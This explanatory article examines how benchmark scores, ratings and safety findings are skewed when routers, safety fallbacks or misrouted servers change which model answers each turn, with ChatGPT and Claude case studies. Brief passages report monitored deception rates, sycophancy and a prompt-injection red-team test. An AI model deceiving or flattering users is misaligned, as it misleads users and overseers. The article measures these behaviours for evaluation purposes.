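# Measuring deployed AI behaviour when the answering model varies per turn

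## What is measured when several models answer under one name

Most people choose a language model, the program behind an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, by picking a name from a menu. In many products, several models now answer under one name, and software chooses which of them answers each request. Evaluators still report benchmark scores, user ratings and safety findings under that name. Whether these results hold for the named model depends on which models answered and how the software chose them.

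A turn is one request and its answer. A session is the whole conversation containing the turn, or the whole run of an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps. The requested model is the one the user selected. The answering model is the one that produced the answer in a given turn. The served system is everything behind the product name, including the switching software and the models' standing instructions.

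In an example session of five turns, a student selects Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's Claude app and asks how vaccines work, then how a virus enters a cell. At turn 3, the student asks which changes let a virus infect a new species. A safety classifier, an automated check that can block or redirect a request, flags the question, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers it. Opus 5 also answers turn 4, a request for a shorter version. The student then manually switches back to Fable 5.2, which turns the whole exchange into a revision sheet at turn 5. The student rates the session four stars out of five.

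The session is fictional, but the app does switch models this way. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it re-runs a blocked request on an Opus model, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and leaves the menu on Opus until the user changes it.

Fable 5.2 wrote three of the five answers behind the four-star rating, and the last of those relied on two answers by Opus 5. The rating describes the served system well enough, at least for students who ask such things. We can treat it as a rating of Fable 5.2 only by assuming, without evidence from the rating itself, that Opus 5 handled turns 3 and 4 about as well as Fable 5.2 would have, and that the revision sheet would have been much the same if it had been based on Fable 5.2's own answers.

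### How the answering model changes within a session

A router is a component that chooses which model answers each request, and the most common reason to use one is cost. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it placed a router in front of a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as “think hard about this”. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, the coding assistant Copilot also reserves expensive reasoning models for problems that need them, and it avoids switching models mid-session, which GitHub found raised costs without much gain in quality.

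Routing can also depend on the topic. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the person had first selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, added in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025) that this routing works message by message and that the switch is temporary.

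The switch in the student's session was a safety fallback. A fallback is a second model that answers when a block or a fault prevents the requested model from doing so. Anthropic's classifiers are small AI systems, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and they look for harmful outputs as well as risky requests. They also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has its own safeguards and fallback, so a session that has already moved down to Opus 5 can move down again.

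Other switches have little to do with the user's request. Subscribers to ChatGPT's $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continue automatically on GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached the limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The fallback would not appear in the menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so paying users could receive answers from a model they could not select.

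Failover, a switch to another model because of load or an outage, is the kind of switch closest to random. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models and lets developers list models in order of preference. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error sends the request to the next model on the list by default, and the response names the model that answered. These errors include downtime, which may be more or less random, but also moderation flags and requests that exceed the permitted length, which depend on what the session contains.

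The model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI offers developers the bare name gpt-5 alongside a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, which locks the version. In Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic lets users write "sonnet" for the latest Sonnet model. An update can therefore occur during a long agent run or a study lasting several weeks without any sign in the answers. A result for one version does not automatically hold for the next, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats generalisation to a new version as uncertain until someone replicates the finding.

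### Three quantities that share a name

An estimand is the exact quantity that an evaluator wants to estimate. Medical statisticians have had to define it strictly because patients in drug trials can switch medicines, much as a deployed system can switch models. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) classes such a switch as an intercurrent event, which is something that happens after treatment begins and affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist at all. The guidance recommends that sponsors decide how the estimand treats these events before they design the trial. AI evaluators also need to specify their estimand. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 points out that a single accuracy figure can mean performance on one fixed set of questions or performance across all questions of that sort, and the two need different calculations.

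When a system switches models, a single figure could be an estimate of any of at least three quantities. In the definitions below, m is the requested model, X is a request, H is the session history up to that request, A is the answering model, and Y is the rating of the answer, 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. E means an average.

The *model-alone value* is the average rating if m answered every turn:

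E[ Y(m) ]

Y(m) is the rating a turn would receive if model m had written its answer and every earlier answer in the session. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for the average outcome if a router had sent every query to one model.

The *served-system value* weights each model's behaviour by its propensity, the probability p(a | X, H) that the turn goes to model a, given the request and the history:

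E[ Σₐ p(a | X, H) · q(a, X, H) ]

q(a, X, H) is the average rating of the answers that users receive from model a to request X after history H. The sum runs over all the models behind the name, and the average covers the requests and histories that arise while switching is on. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) write the value of a decision rule π more compactly in *Knowing When to Intervene* as V(π) = E[Y(π)]. Their rules set when to intervene in an agent's run, based on the history, for example to review a proposed action. The same notation works for a rule that chooses the answering model.

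The *as-answered value* is the average rating over the turns that m in fact answered:

E[ Y | A = m ]

An invented example with two kinds of turn is enough to distinguish the three. For now, the example leaves out any effect of the history.

| Kind of turn | Turns per 100 | Good answers, requested model | Good answers, fallback | Propensity for the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 90% | 70% | 0 |
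| Sensitive | 20 | 50% | 30% | 0.75 |

If the requested model answered every turn, it would give 72 good answers on the routine turns and 10 on the sensitive ones, or 82%. In the served system, 15 of the sensitive turns go to the fallback, which gives 4.5 good answers on them. The requested model gives 2.5 on the remaining sensitive turns, so the system's total is 79%. On the 85 turns it answers, the requested model gives 74.5 good answers, or 88%. Switching to a weaker model makes the product slightly worse, but it makes the requested model look better than it is because that model is scored on fewer sensitive turns.

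The drug regulator's guidance has a close counterpart to each of the three values. Its treatment-policy strategy counts a patient's outcome whatever else the patient took, which corresponds to the served-system value. Its hypothetical strategy estimates what the outcome would have been without the switch, which corresponds to the model-alone value. Its while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the switch. This is close to the as-answered value, which would also include turn 5 of the student's session, after Fable 5.2 had returned. The guidance also describes a composite strategy that counts the switch itself as a failure, which gives a fourth value, 74.5%, for the same hundred turns in the example.

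The FDA notes that the hypothetical strategy “if the patient does not take additional medication” is ambiguous, since the medicine might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. “If Fable 5.2 had answered every turn” is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that someone turned the classifier off and left the requests as they were, or that the users asked nothing that would trigger it. These are different populations of requests, and in the example the value is 82% under the first reading and near 90% under the second. The model-alone value here uses the first reading, with the same requests and switching turned off.

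### Selection and carryover

Two sources of error can make an evaluator's records differ from what the evaluator wants to measure. The simpler one is selection, which occurs because the turns sent to a model are not a random sample of all turns. Frauen and colleagues describe a router that assigns harder queries to a larger model, so that a simple comparison of the records makes the larger model look worse. In the table above, selection favours the requested model. The fallback's recorded success rate is 30% because it received only sensitive turns, but it would have reached 62% on the full hundred. The records therefore show a 58-point gap between the two models when the true gap is 20 points.

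Collecting more of the same records does not help, since a million turns would only make the 88% and the 30% more precise. The missing information is how each model would have done on the turns it did not get, and deployed systems rarely produce it. *RouterWorld* (2026), a benchmark for routers, notes that running every candidate on every request costs too much at that scale. Dividing the records by what happened does not solve the problem either. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) examines a related comparison, between agent runs that retrieved a stored skill and runs that skipped it. The agent's own behaviour determined which group each run fell into, so the difference is not the effect of the skill. For much the same reason, the FDA guidance objects to comparing patients by whether they actually switched.

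Anthropic can also use output classifiers to block a Fable answer after it has begun to appear. The turns left in the requested model's record have then passed a filter on the answer as well as the question, so the model could look better than it is even in a comparison restricted to identical requests.

Carryover is the effect of an earlier turn's model on later turns that another model answers. It begins at a handoff, where one model takes over a history that another has written. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured it by splitting a coding agent's runs partway and letting either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch from the larger model to the smaller, the later commands differed from those of the original run by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.23 when the same model continued. Both models were small and solved almost none of the tasks, so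 the result is much better evidence of how far a switch changes the course of a run than of how often it changes success. The effect may be weaker in ordinary conversation. The natural comparison there, set out in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), is between a model finishing another's dialogue and the same model finishing its own.

Carryover changes the figures in the example. Suppose that 20 of the 80 routine turns come after a fallback answer in the same session, and that the requested model, building on weaker material, succeeds on 80% of them instead of 90%. The served-system value falls from 79% to 77%, and the as-answered value from 88% to 85%. The model-alone value stays at 82% because that scenario has no fallback answers. The two points lost from the served-system value come from turns labelled with the requested model's name.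 Sawarni and colleagues make the general point about interventions in agent runs that one intervention changes which situations arise later, so adding up the effects of single steps does not in general give the value of the whole rule.

### Whose question each quantity answers

A buyer wants the served-system value for their own requests, because the propensities depend on those requests, sometimes heavily. Anthropic currently does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research because so many of those queries fall back. A biology laboratory that relied on an average over the general public would therefore get a different mixture of models from the one the average describes. The app and Anthropic's API are also different served systems under the same model name, since developers who use Fable through the API get no fallback unless they configure one, and without it a blocked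 request stops.

Researchers who compare models, or who track progress from one generation to the next, usually need the model-alone value, which is also the hardest to get. Huang (2026) argues in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that, even without any switching, a leaderboard row gives the score of a whole configuration of model, tools, instructions and stopping rule. A fallback adds a second model to that configuration. A claim about the model alone needs further support from the study design, such as testing each model in several scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control logic around a model) and several models in each scaffold.

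A safety assessor may need all three values. The assessor would use the model-alone value to estimate what the model could do for an attacker who gets past the classifier, and the served-system value to estimate the harm that ordinary access to the product makes possible. The as-answered value suits a review of what the model delivered to users over some past period, but it would be a mistake to read it as a property of the model. If the classifier in the table caught all 20 sensitive turns instead of 15, the as-answered value would rise from 88% to 90% without any change to the model.

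## ChatGPT's router: a model chosen for each message

When a ChatGPT user selected GPT-5 in August 2025, any of four models could answer. OpenAI called the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking in its system card, a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Each had a mini version that took over once the user reached a usage limit. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from live use, including when users switched models, how often people preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. OpenAI planned to merge the models into one “in the near future”.

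The GPT-5 that OpenAI offered developers through its API differed from the GPT-5 in ChatGPT. It came in three sizes (regular, mini and nano), all versions of the thinking model, and developers could set each to one of four reasoning levels.

Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* called GPT-5 a system because it was the first leading chat product to use different weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to answer similar queries. Earlier chat products had long had safety checkers and other parts around the model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI's public presentation deliberately leaves the meaning of "model" unclear. The meaning is unclear, but the claim that OpenAI intended this is harder to support, since the system card gives each component its own name.

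### Separate scores for the parts

OpenAI's safety results for GPT-5 are mostly results for those components. The system card concentrates on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main and leaves the other models to an appendix. OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged deception in 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, against 4.8% for o3, the previous reasoning model. OpenAI also had early data from real traffic on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, but this too was for a single component, gpt-5-main. Its rate was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

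One assessment came closer to testing the product. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in a file or web page hijacks the model. OpenAI had them target ChatGPT's defences and its connections to other services rather than the model alone. The attack success rates in the same part of the card are again for single models. For gpt-5-thinking, the rate was 56.8% when the attacker had up to ten attempts.

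In its summary of the card, OpenAI states that the GPT-5 system outperforms earlier models and is more useful for real queries. The summary contains no score for the routed mixture and no figure for the share of turns each model answered.

Readers cannot work out the router's score by averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that the fast model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the reasoning model 80, and that both get the same 55 right. The fast model alone then gets 5 right, the reasoning model alone gets 25, and both get the other 15 wrong. The router could score anywhere from 55, worse than either model, to 85, better than either, depending on which questions it sends to each. The range is the same even if the router sends exactly half of the questions to each model, so knowing the share of traffic would not be enough to work out the score.

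An API test of GPT-5 is a sound way to learn about gpt-5-thinking, but it cannot support a statement about what people get in ChatGPT. The test measures gpt-5-thinking or one of its smaller versions, at a reasoning level the tester picked, while a ChatGPT user with the same question might have received an answer from gpt-5-main. According to the system card, ChatGPT also has web browsing on by default, while many API queries run without it, and this difference matters a good deal for factual errors.

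### Early impressions of GPT-5

The router had problems at launch. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and blamed the router when its answers disappointed them. Within a week of the launch, OpenAI said that it had fixed bugs in the routing. Anand Chowdhary, the cofounder of a company that sells AI software, told Goldman that routing felt "like magic" when it worked and "broken" when it didn't.

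In those days, a poor answer to a hard question could mean that GPT-5 was not up to the question or that the router had wrongly sent it to the fast model. Later in August, OpenAI made the two easier to tell apart. The Decoder reported that the company had added manual “Fast” and “Thinking” modes beside the automatic one, and that users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. Impressions from before that change mostly reflect an unknown mixture of models, affected to an unknown degree by a routing fault.

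Other changes in the same week make it hard to tell how much the router contributed to the disappointment. OpenAI withdrew the older models from ChatGPT without notice, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It also cut paying customers' allowance for reasoning and later raised it to 3,000 messages a week. According to Willison, chats begun with GPT-4o continued in GPT-5, and chats begun with o3 continued in GPT-5-Thinking, so the first GPT-5 answer in an old chat was a handoff. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that the real problem was that GPT-5 did not feel like much of an advance on GPT-4. The early reactions are consistent with both his explanation and the one that blames the router.

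Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suggested to Goldman that the router sometimes sends parts of one query to different models and combines the results, but could not confirm this. OpenAI's description mentions only a choice between models. If the router does split queries, even a log with one model name per turn would be wrong for some turns.

### A router that learns from its users

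OpenAI trains the router on feedback, so it is meant to keep changing even after faults are fixed. Each change alters the mix of models answering under the same name, and therefore affects any result that depends on which turns each model receives.

Suppose 80 of every 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard. The fast model correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, while the reasoning model correctly answers 92% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. At first, the router sends 10 easy and 10 hard questions to the reasoning model. After some months of training, it sends 16 hard questions and no easy ones.

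| Share of good answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model, on the turns it answered | 84% | 88% |
| Reasoning model, on the turns it answered | 86% | 80% |
| Served system | 84% | 86% |

Neither model has changed, but the weaker one now has a higher recorded score than the stronger one because the router has become better at assigning questions. On the full hundred questions, the fast model would still score 80% and the reasoning model 90%.

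In the notation of the previous section, the propensity p and the average rating q each need a date, here a subscript 1 or 2. If the requests and histories stay the same, the change in the served-system value between two dates splits into two parts:

V₂ − V₁ = E[ Σₐ (p₂ − p₁) · q₁ ] + E[ Σₐ p₂ · (q₂ − q₁) ]

The first part comes from the router and the second from the models. In the example, the second part is zero, so the router accounts for the whole gain of about two points. An evaluator who sees only the total cannot separate the two parts. In practice, the requests also change, because users learn what the router responds to, such as the phrase "think hard about this".

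User preference rates are a natural measure of whether the product is good, but they are also among the signals that train the router. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, training on preferences could move turns towards the more flattering model, and satisfaction would rise while the answers became less honest. OpenAI saw a version of this risk in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable. Training on measured correctness should have the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger depends on how the signals are weighted, and OpenAI's summary of the card does not include the weights. An outcome not used to train the router would be a safer measure of the product.

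### Routing by the state of the user

OpenAI first planned its September 2025 safety routing for users in acute distress. It chose reasoning models because they spend longer on the context before they answer. In OpenAI's tests, these models also followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get around them.

Turley's statement, which Willison reproduced on 28 September, refers to a wider category, “sensitive and emotional topics”. Messages on these topics could go to either a reasoning model or a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations. Turley compared this to routing hard questions to a reasoning model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

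Users soon tested what triggered the switch. According to The Decoder, a user named Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a variant labelled gpt-5-chat-safety, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Users also identified a variant labelled gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to receive requests for something potentially illegal. The tests were informal, but other users got similar results.

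If they are right, asking ChatGPT which model is active is a poor way to find out. The router chooses a model for each message, so it can send the question to a different model from the one that wrote the previous answer. Questions about the model's identity are also fairly similar to those that Lex found would trigger a switch. The reply might correctly name the model that wrote it but be wrong about which model wrote the previous answer. A later section covers external tests, which try to avoid relying on the system's self-reports.

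Many of the objections came from paying subscribers who had chosen a model and wanted to keep it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that they could not turn the routing off and had no clear sign of when it happened. One subscriber described the menu as “basically UI theater”. Others found the switching patronising, or thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults. Someone who thinks OpenAI was right to route people in crisis to a safer model can still accept the complaint about disclosure, since OpenAI could have labelled the answers without changing the routing.

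The destination changed within weeks. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, and reported that it now handled these conversations just as well as GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, sensitive messages from users who had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model went to GPT-5 Instant. Any comparison of September with October would therefore reflect both the change in routing and the update to the fast model.

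### Confounding by indication

Safety routing creates a problem that medical researchers call confounding by indication, in which the reason for a treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome. Doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so the patients who take them often do worse, even when the drugs help. In ChatGPT, signs of distress are the indication and the choice of model is the treatment.

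In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 involve a user in distress. Of those 1,000, 40% would end badly with the default model and 30% with the safer model. Of the other 99,000, 1% end badly with the default model. If the router sends exactly those 1,000 to the safer model, 30% of the safer model's conversations will end badly, compared with 1% of the default model's. The safer model will look thirty times worse, although it has prevented 100 bad endings. The default model's rate will also fall, from 1.4% before routing to 1.0% after, because it no longer handles the distressed users.

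Comparing only distressed users does not fully solve this. The distressed users who stay with the default model are the ones the detector missed, and they probably expressed their distress less openly. If the detector missed nobody, the default model would have no distressed users to compare with. The statistical corrections for selection described in a later section also require each model to have received some similar turns.

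Testing both models on the same conversations avoids the problem, and OpenAI has run several such tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. On an automated evaluation with more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model complied with OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous GPT-5. These results are good evidence that the model improved. However, OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

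OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in actual use as it rolled out the improved model and additional safeguards. This estimate is for the served system. OpenAI's changes in this period included rerouting sensitive conversations, so we cannot credit the whole 65% to the new model.

The same publication has the closest figures to an estimate of how many messages take the safety route. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% suggested psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so together they cover at most 0.09% of messages. These are estimates of how common distress is, and the router could redirect a very different share of messages. OpenAI notes that a detector for such rare cases has to accept some false alarms. If 0.1% of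 messages were truly sensitive, and a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would redirect about 1.1% of all messages, and only one in twelve of those would be sensitive. The safer model's record would then consist mainly of ordinary conversations, which would obscure most of what it did for people in distress.

### The retreat from automatic selection

OpenAI has since removed much of the switching that it introduced with GPT-5, though it has kept the safety route longer than the rest. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost-cutting, while OpenAI's note, quoted by Croma,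 said it was meant to “maximise choice”. The date matters more to researchers than the motive, because a study of free users that ran through December measured two different systems.

Automatic switching became a setting for paying users in March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, from mid-2026, again says that Instant could hand complex requests to Thinking. The page calls this the default for all logged-in users and does not explain how it fits with the December change. It also warns that ChatGPT might not show a trace of brief reasoning, so a missing trace did not prove that Instant had answered.

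In August 2026, OpenAI came close to the merger it had planned a year earlier. 9to5Mac reported that Instant and Thinking would both use GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider for the amount of thinking. On 14 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced the end of automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on those two plans, though ChatGPT could still switch for safety. OpenAI says typing "think harder" no longer changes the level of thinking on these plans, so a prompt that triggered the reasoning model in a 2025 study will not do so now. As of December 2026, OpenAI still offers automatic thinking as a setting for business customers, and the fallbacks after usage limits remain.

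When one model runs at several thinking levels, its name is a better guide to what answered, but still an incomplete one. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings because users preferred faster answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake, and corrected this on 4 February. Anyone who tested Extended in between got a model that thought for less time than before, under the same model name and setting label.

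Selection bias remains when users choose the setting themselves. People turn the slider up for questions they expect to be hard, so ratings of the High setting come disproportionately from hard questions, much as the reasoning model's ratings did when the router chose the model. The router's probabilities of choosing each model at least exist in OpenAI's systems, whereas nobody has a record of why a user moved the slider.

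## Anthropic's 2025 routing fault: a small share of requests, a large share of users

The servers behind a model name can change while the model stays the same. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. Sonnet 4 still wrote them, so the name was correct and users had no sign that anything had changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, covers this fault and two others that overlapped with it. It does not suggest that a request's difficulty or topic affected whether it was misrouted, so selection bias is less of a worry here than with ChatGPT's router.

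### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). When the fault began on 5 August, Anthropic was about to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of 1 million tokens, a fivefold increase according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). Developers had to request the larger window with a special header, and Willison (2025) noted on 12 August that only customers who had bought at least $400 of API credits could use it. The first misrouted users therefore got a configuration that Anthropic had not yet released, and later ones got one they had not requested.

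At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests there. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google Cloud's Vertex AI by 16 September. Installation on Amazon's Bedrock was finished by 18 September, according to *最近発生した 3 件の問題のポストモーテム* (2025), a Japanese translation of an updated version of Anthropic's postmortem.

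Users of Bedrock and Vertex AI were much less exposed. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and was below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000, on Vertex AI. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI that August would almost certainly have missed the fault.

Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Some open models have a similar known weakness. A model card for Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, warns that a common serving program applies the same long-context scaling to every input, which can hurt performance on shorter texts (Hugging Face, *remove part about long context modifications*). Anthropic may have had a similar problem, but there is no direct evidence for it.

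### From requests to users

On 9 September, Anthropic told users in *Model output quality* (2025) that the fault had affected “a small percentage” of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, it added that about 30% of Claude Code users had sent at least one message that went to the wrong type of server. The 0.8% and 16% are shares of requests, the latter during a single hour, while the 30% is a share of users over about a month. Under Anthropic's updated wording, that share is of all Claude Code users who made requests in that period, including any who used only other models, so the share among Sonnet 4 users may have been higher.

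The shares differ so much mainly because each user sends many requests. If each turn has a probability p of going to the wrong server, independently of the others, a session of n turns escapes only if every one of its turns does. The probability of at least one misrouted turn is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of requests are misrouted, a user who sends 20 requests has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of having at least one misrouted. At Anthropic's initial rate of 0.8%, that chance would reach 30% after about 45 requests. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, it would be about 29% after two.

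Programmers using a coding agent can send 45 requests quickly, because the agent calls the model again after each command it runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical Claude Code session had about four user prompts, each followed by about 10 actions. If every action needs its own request, a session has about 40 requests, and at the 0.8% rate there is a 27% chance that at least one is misrouted. The data begin in October 2025, after the fault, so sessions during it may have been shorter or longer.

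Session lengths also vary widely. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent records from the University of Washington, the average session has about 80 model calls, while the medians are 1 call started by the user and 13 started by the result of a tool. At the 0.8% rate, the formula gives 47% for 80 calls and 11% for 14. The 47% overstates the share of sessions touched, because a few very long sessions pull up the average but each counts as only one session. The sound method is to apply the formula to each session length and then average the results.

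### How sticky routing concentrates the harm

The formula assumes that turns are independent, but they were not. Anthropic described its routing as “sticky”, meaning that after a request had reached the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Operators route this way to save computation. A server that has already processed a conversation can reuse its intermediate results when the next message arrives, whereas a new server has to process the whole history again. *DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's load balancer, reports that 60% to 70% of requests can benefit from such reuse. In an experiment in *Routing and Cache Retention for Multi-Turn LLM Inference* (2026), a sticky router moved 0.14% of returning requests to a different copy of the model, compared with 50% for a router that rotated through the copies.

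The effect on users is easy to calculate in a simplified model. Let each turn stay on the previous turn's server with probability s. Otherwise the turn gets a fresh assignment, which is wrong with probability p. The overall share of misrouted turns is still p, but a session that has escaped so far can now go wrong only on a fresh assignment. The probability of at least one misrouted turn becomes

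1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − s)p)ⁿ⁻¹

When s = 0, this formula reduces to the earlier one. The table applies it to 1,000 sessions of 20 turns with p = 1%, so on average 200 of the 20,000 turns go to the wrong server in every row.

| Probability of staying on the same server | Sessions touched | Misrouted turns per touched session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |

With no stickiness, nearly a fifth of the sessions get about one bad turn each. With complete stickiness, 10 of the 1,000 sessions get only bad turns and the rest get none. Early bad answers could also affect later turns, even if the session moved back to the right server.

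Stickiness makes the 30% harder to explain because, with fewer fresh assignments, the misrouted requests fall on fewer people. The most likely explanation is that users began many sessions, each with a fresh assignment, and that the misrouting rate was much higher in the last week. For example, if the rate averaged 5% from 29 August to 4 September, someone who began one completely sticky session a day would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted session.

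Anthropic reported that some users “were affected more severely” but not how many, or by how much. The 30% could therefore mean anything from one slightly worse answer per affected user to several lost days of work. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, disagreed about how to interpret it. One considered a single degraded message “basically nothing”, while others pointed out that sticky routing made further bad messages likely. One commenter wanted the full distribution of the impact, which would have settled the matter.

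A router like Google's would probably not have corrected the fault by itself. According to Balseiro and colleagues, Google's router returns a session to the same group of servers as long as the predicted response time is shorter there, after allowing for the savings from reuse. It also steers traffic away from servers that produce many errors. A worse answer that arrives on time doesn't count as a slow response or a server error, so the session would stay where it was. Anthropic has not published its own routing rule.

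### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

An average over all traffic is also a poor way to detect such a rare fault. In an invented example, the right servers succeed on 80% of tasks and the wrong ones on 70%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall success falls by 0.08 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a common rule of thumb sets the size of each sample at 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference. By that rule, an evaluator would need about 4 million answers from before the fault began and 4 million from after. With 16% misrouted, 10,000 answers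 from each period would be enough. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 300 answers from each.

For the direct comparison, the evaluator has to know which configuration produced each answer, and the model name does not show this. The name in a company's records can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Model usage attribution issues* (2025) reports that the company counted some users' Sonnet usage as Opus usage in November 2025.

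People affected by the routing fault did report problems, but their reports did not point to a single cause. In late August, Anthropic introduced two more faults. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The other disrupted how Haiku 3.5, and perhaps other models, selected the next token. A notice of 29 August, copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), attributed poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software rollout that Anthropic had already reversed. Negative reports spiked that day, and Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Most users saw nothing wrong. One Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex AI had never noticed any degradation, as expected from the figure for that platform.

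There are also always some complaints. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) classified Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025 and found that 38% were negative and 20% positive. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, so someone who followed only the long-run trend would have concluded that users liked the product more and more.

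Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. These limits protect users, and engineers could have detected the misrouting without reading conversations. They needed only the length of each request and the type of server that handled it to count short requests on long-context servers. A sample ratio check, which compares the actual split of traffic with the intended one, could have used the same counts.

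Other operators have similar problems. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, calls a failure "silent" when the server reports success and passes every health check but does the task badly. *Ekka* (2026) identifies 90 silent errors in the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs. Operators probably find fewer silent faults than crashes, since standard monitoring checks for crashes and error messages.

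### New monitoring and a second episode

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations. It committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like the misrouting. It also planned tools for debugging problems that users report, without weakening their privacy.

Continuous evaluation should help, but with sticky routing, an evaluation run as one long session may get only one server assignment, however many questions it includes. Even 100 separate sessions would have a 37% chance of missing a completely sticky fault that affects 1% of sessions.

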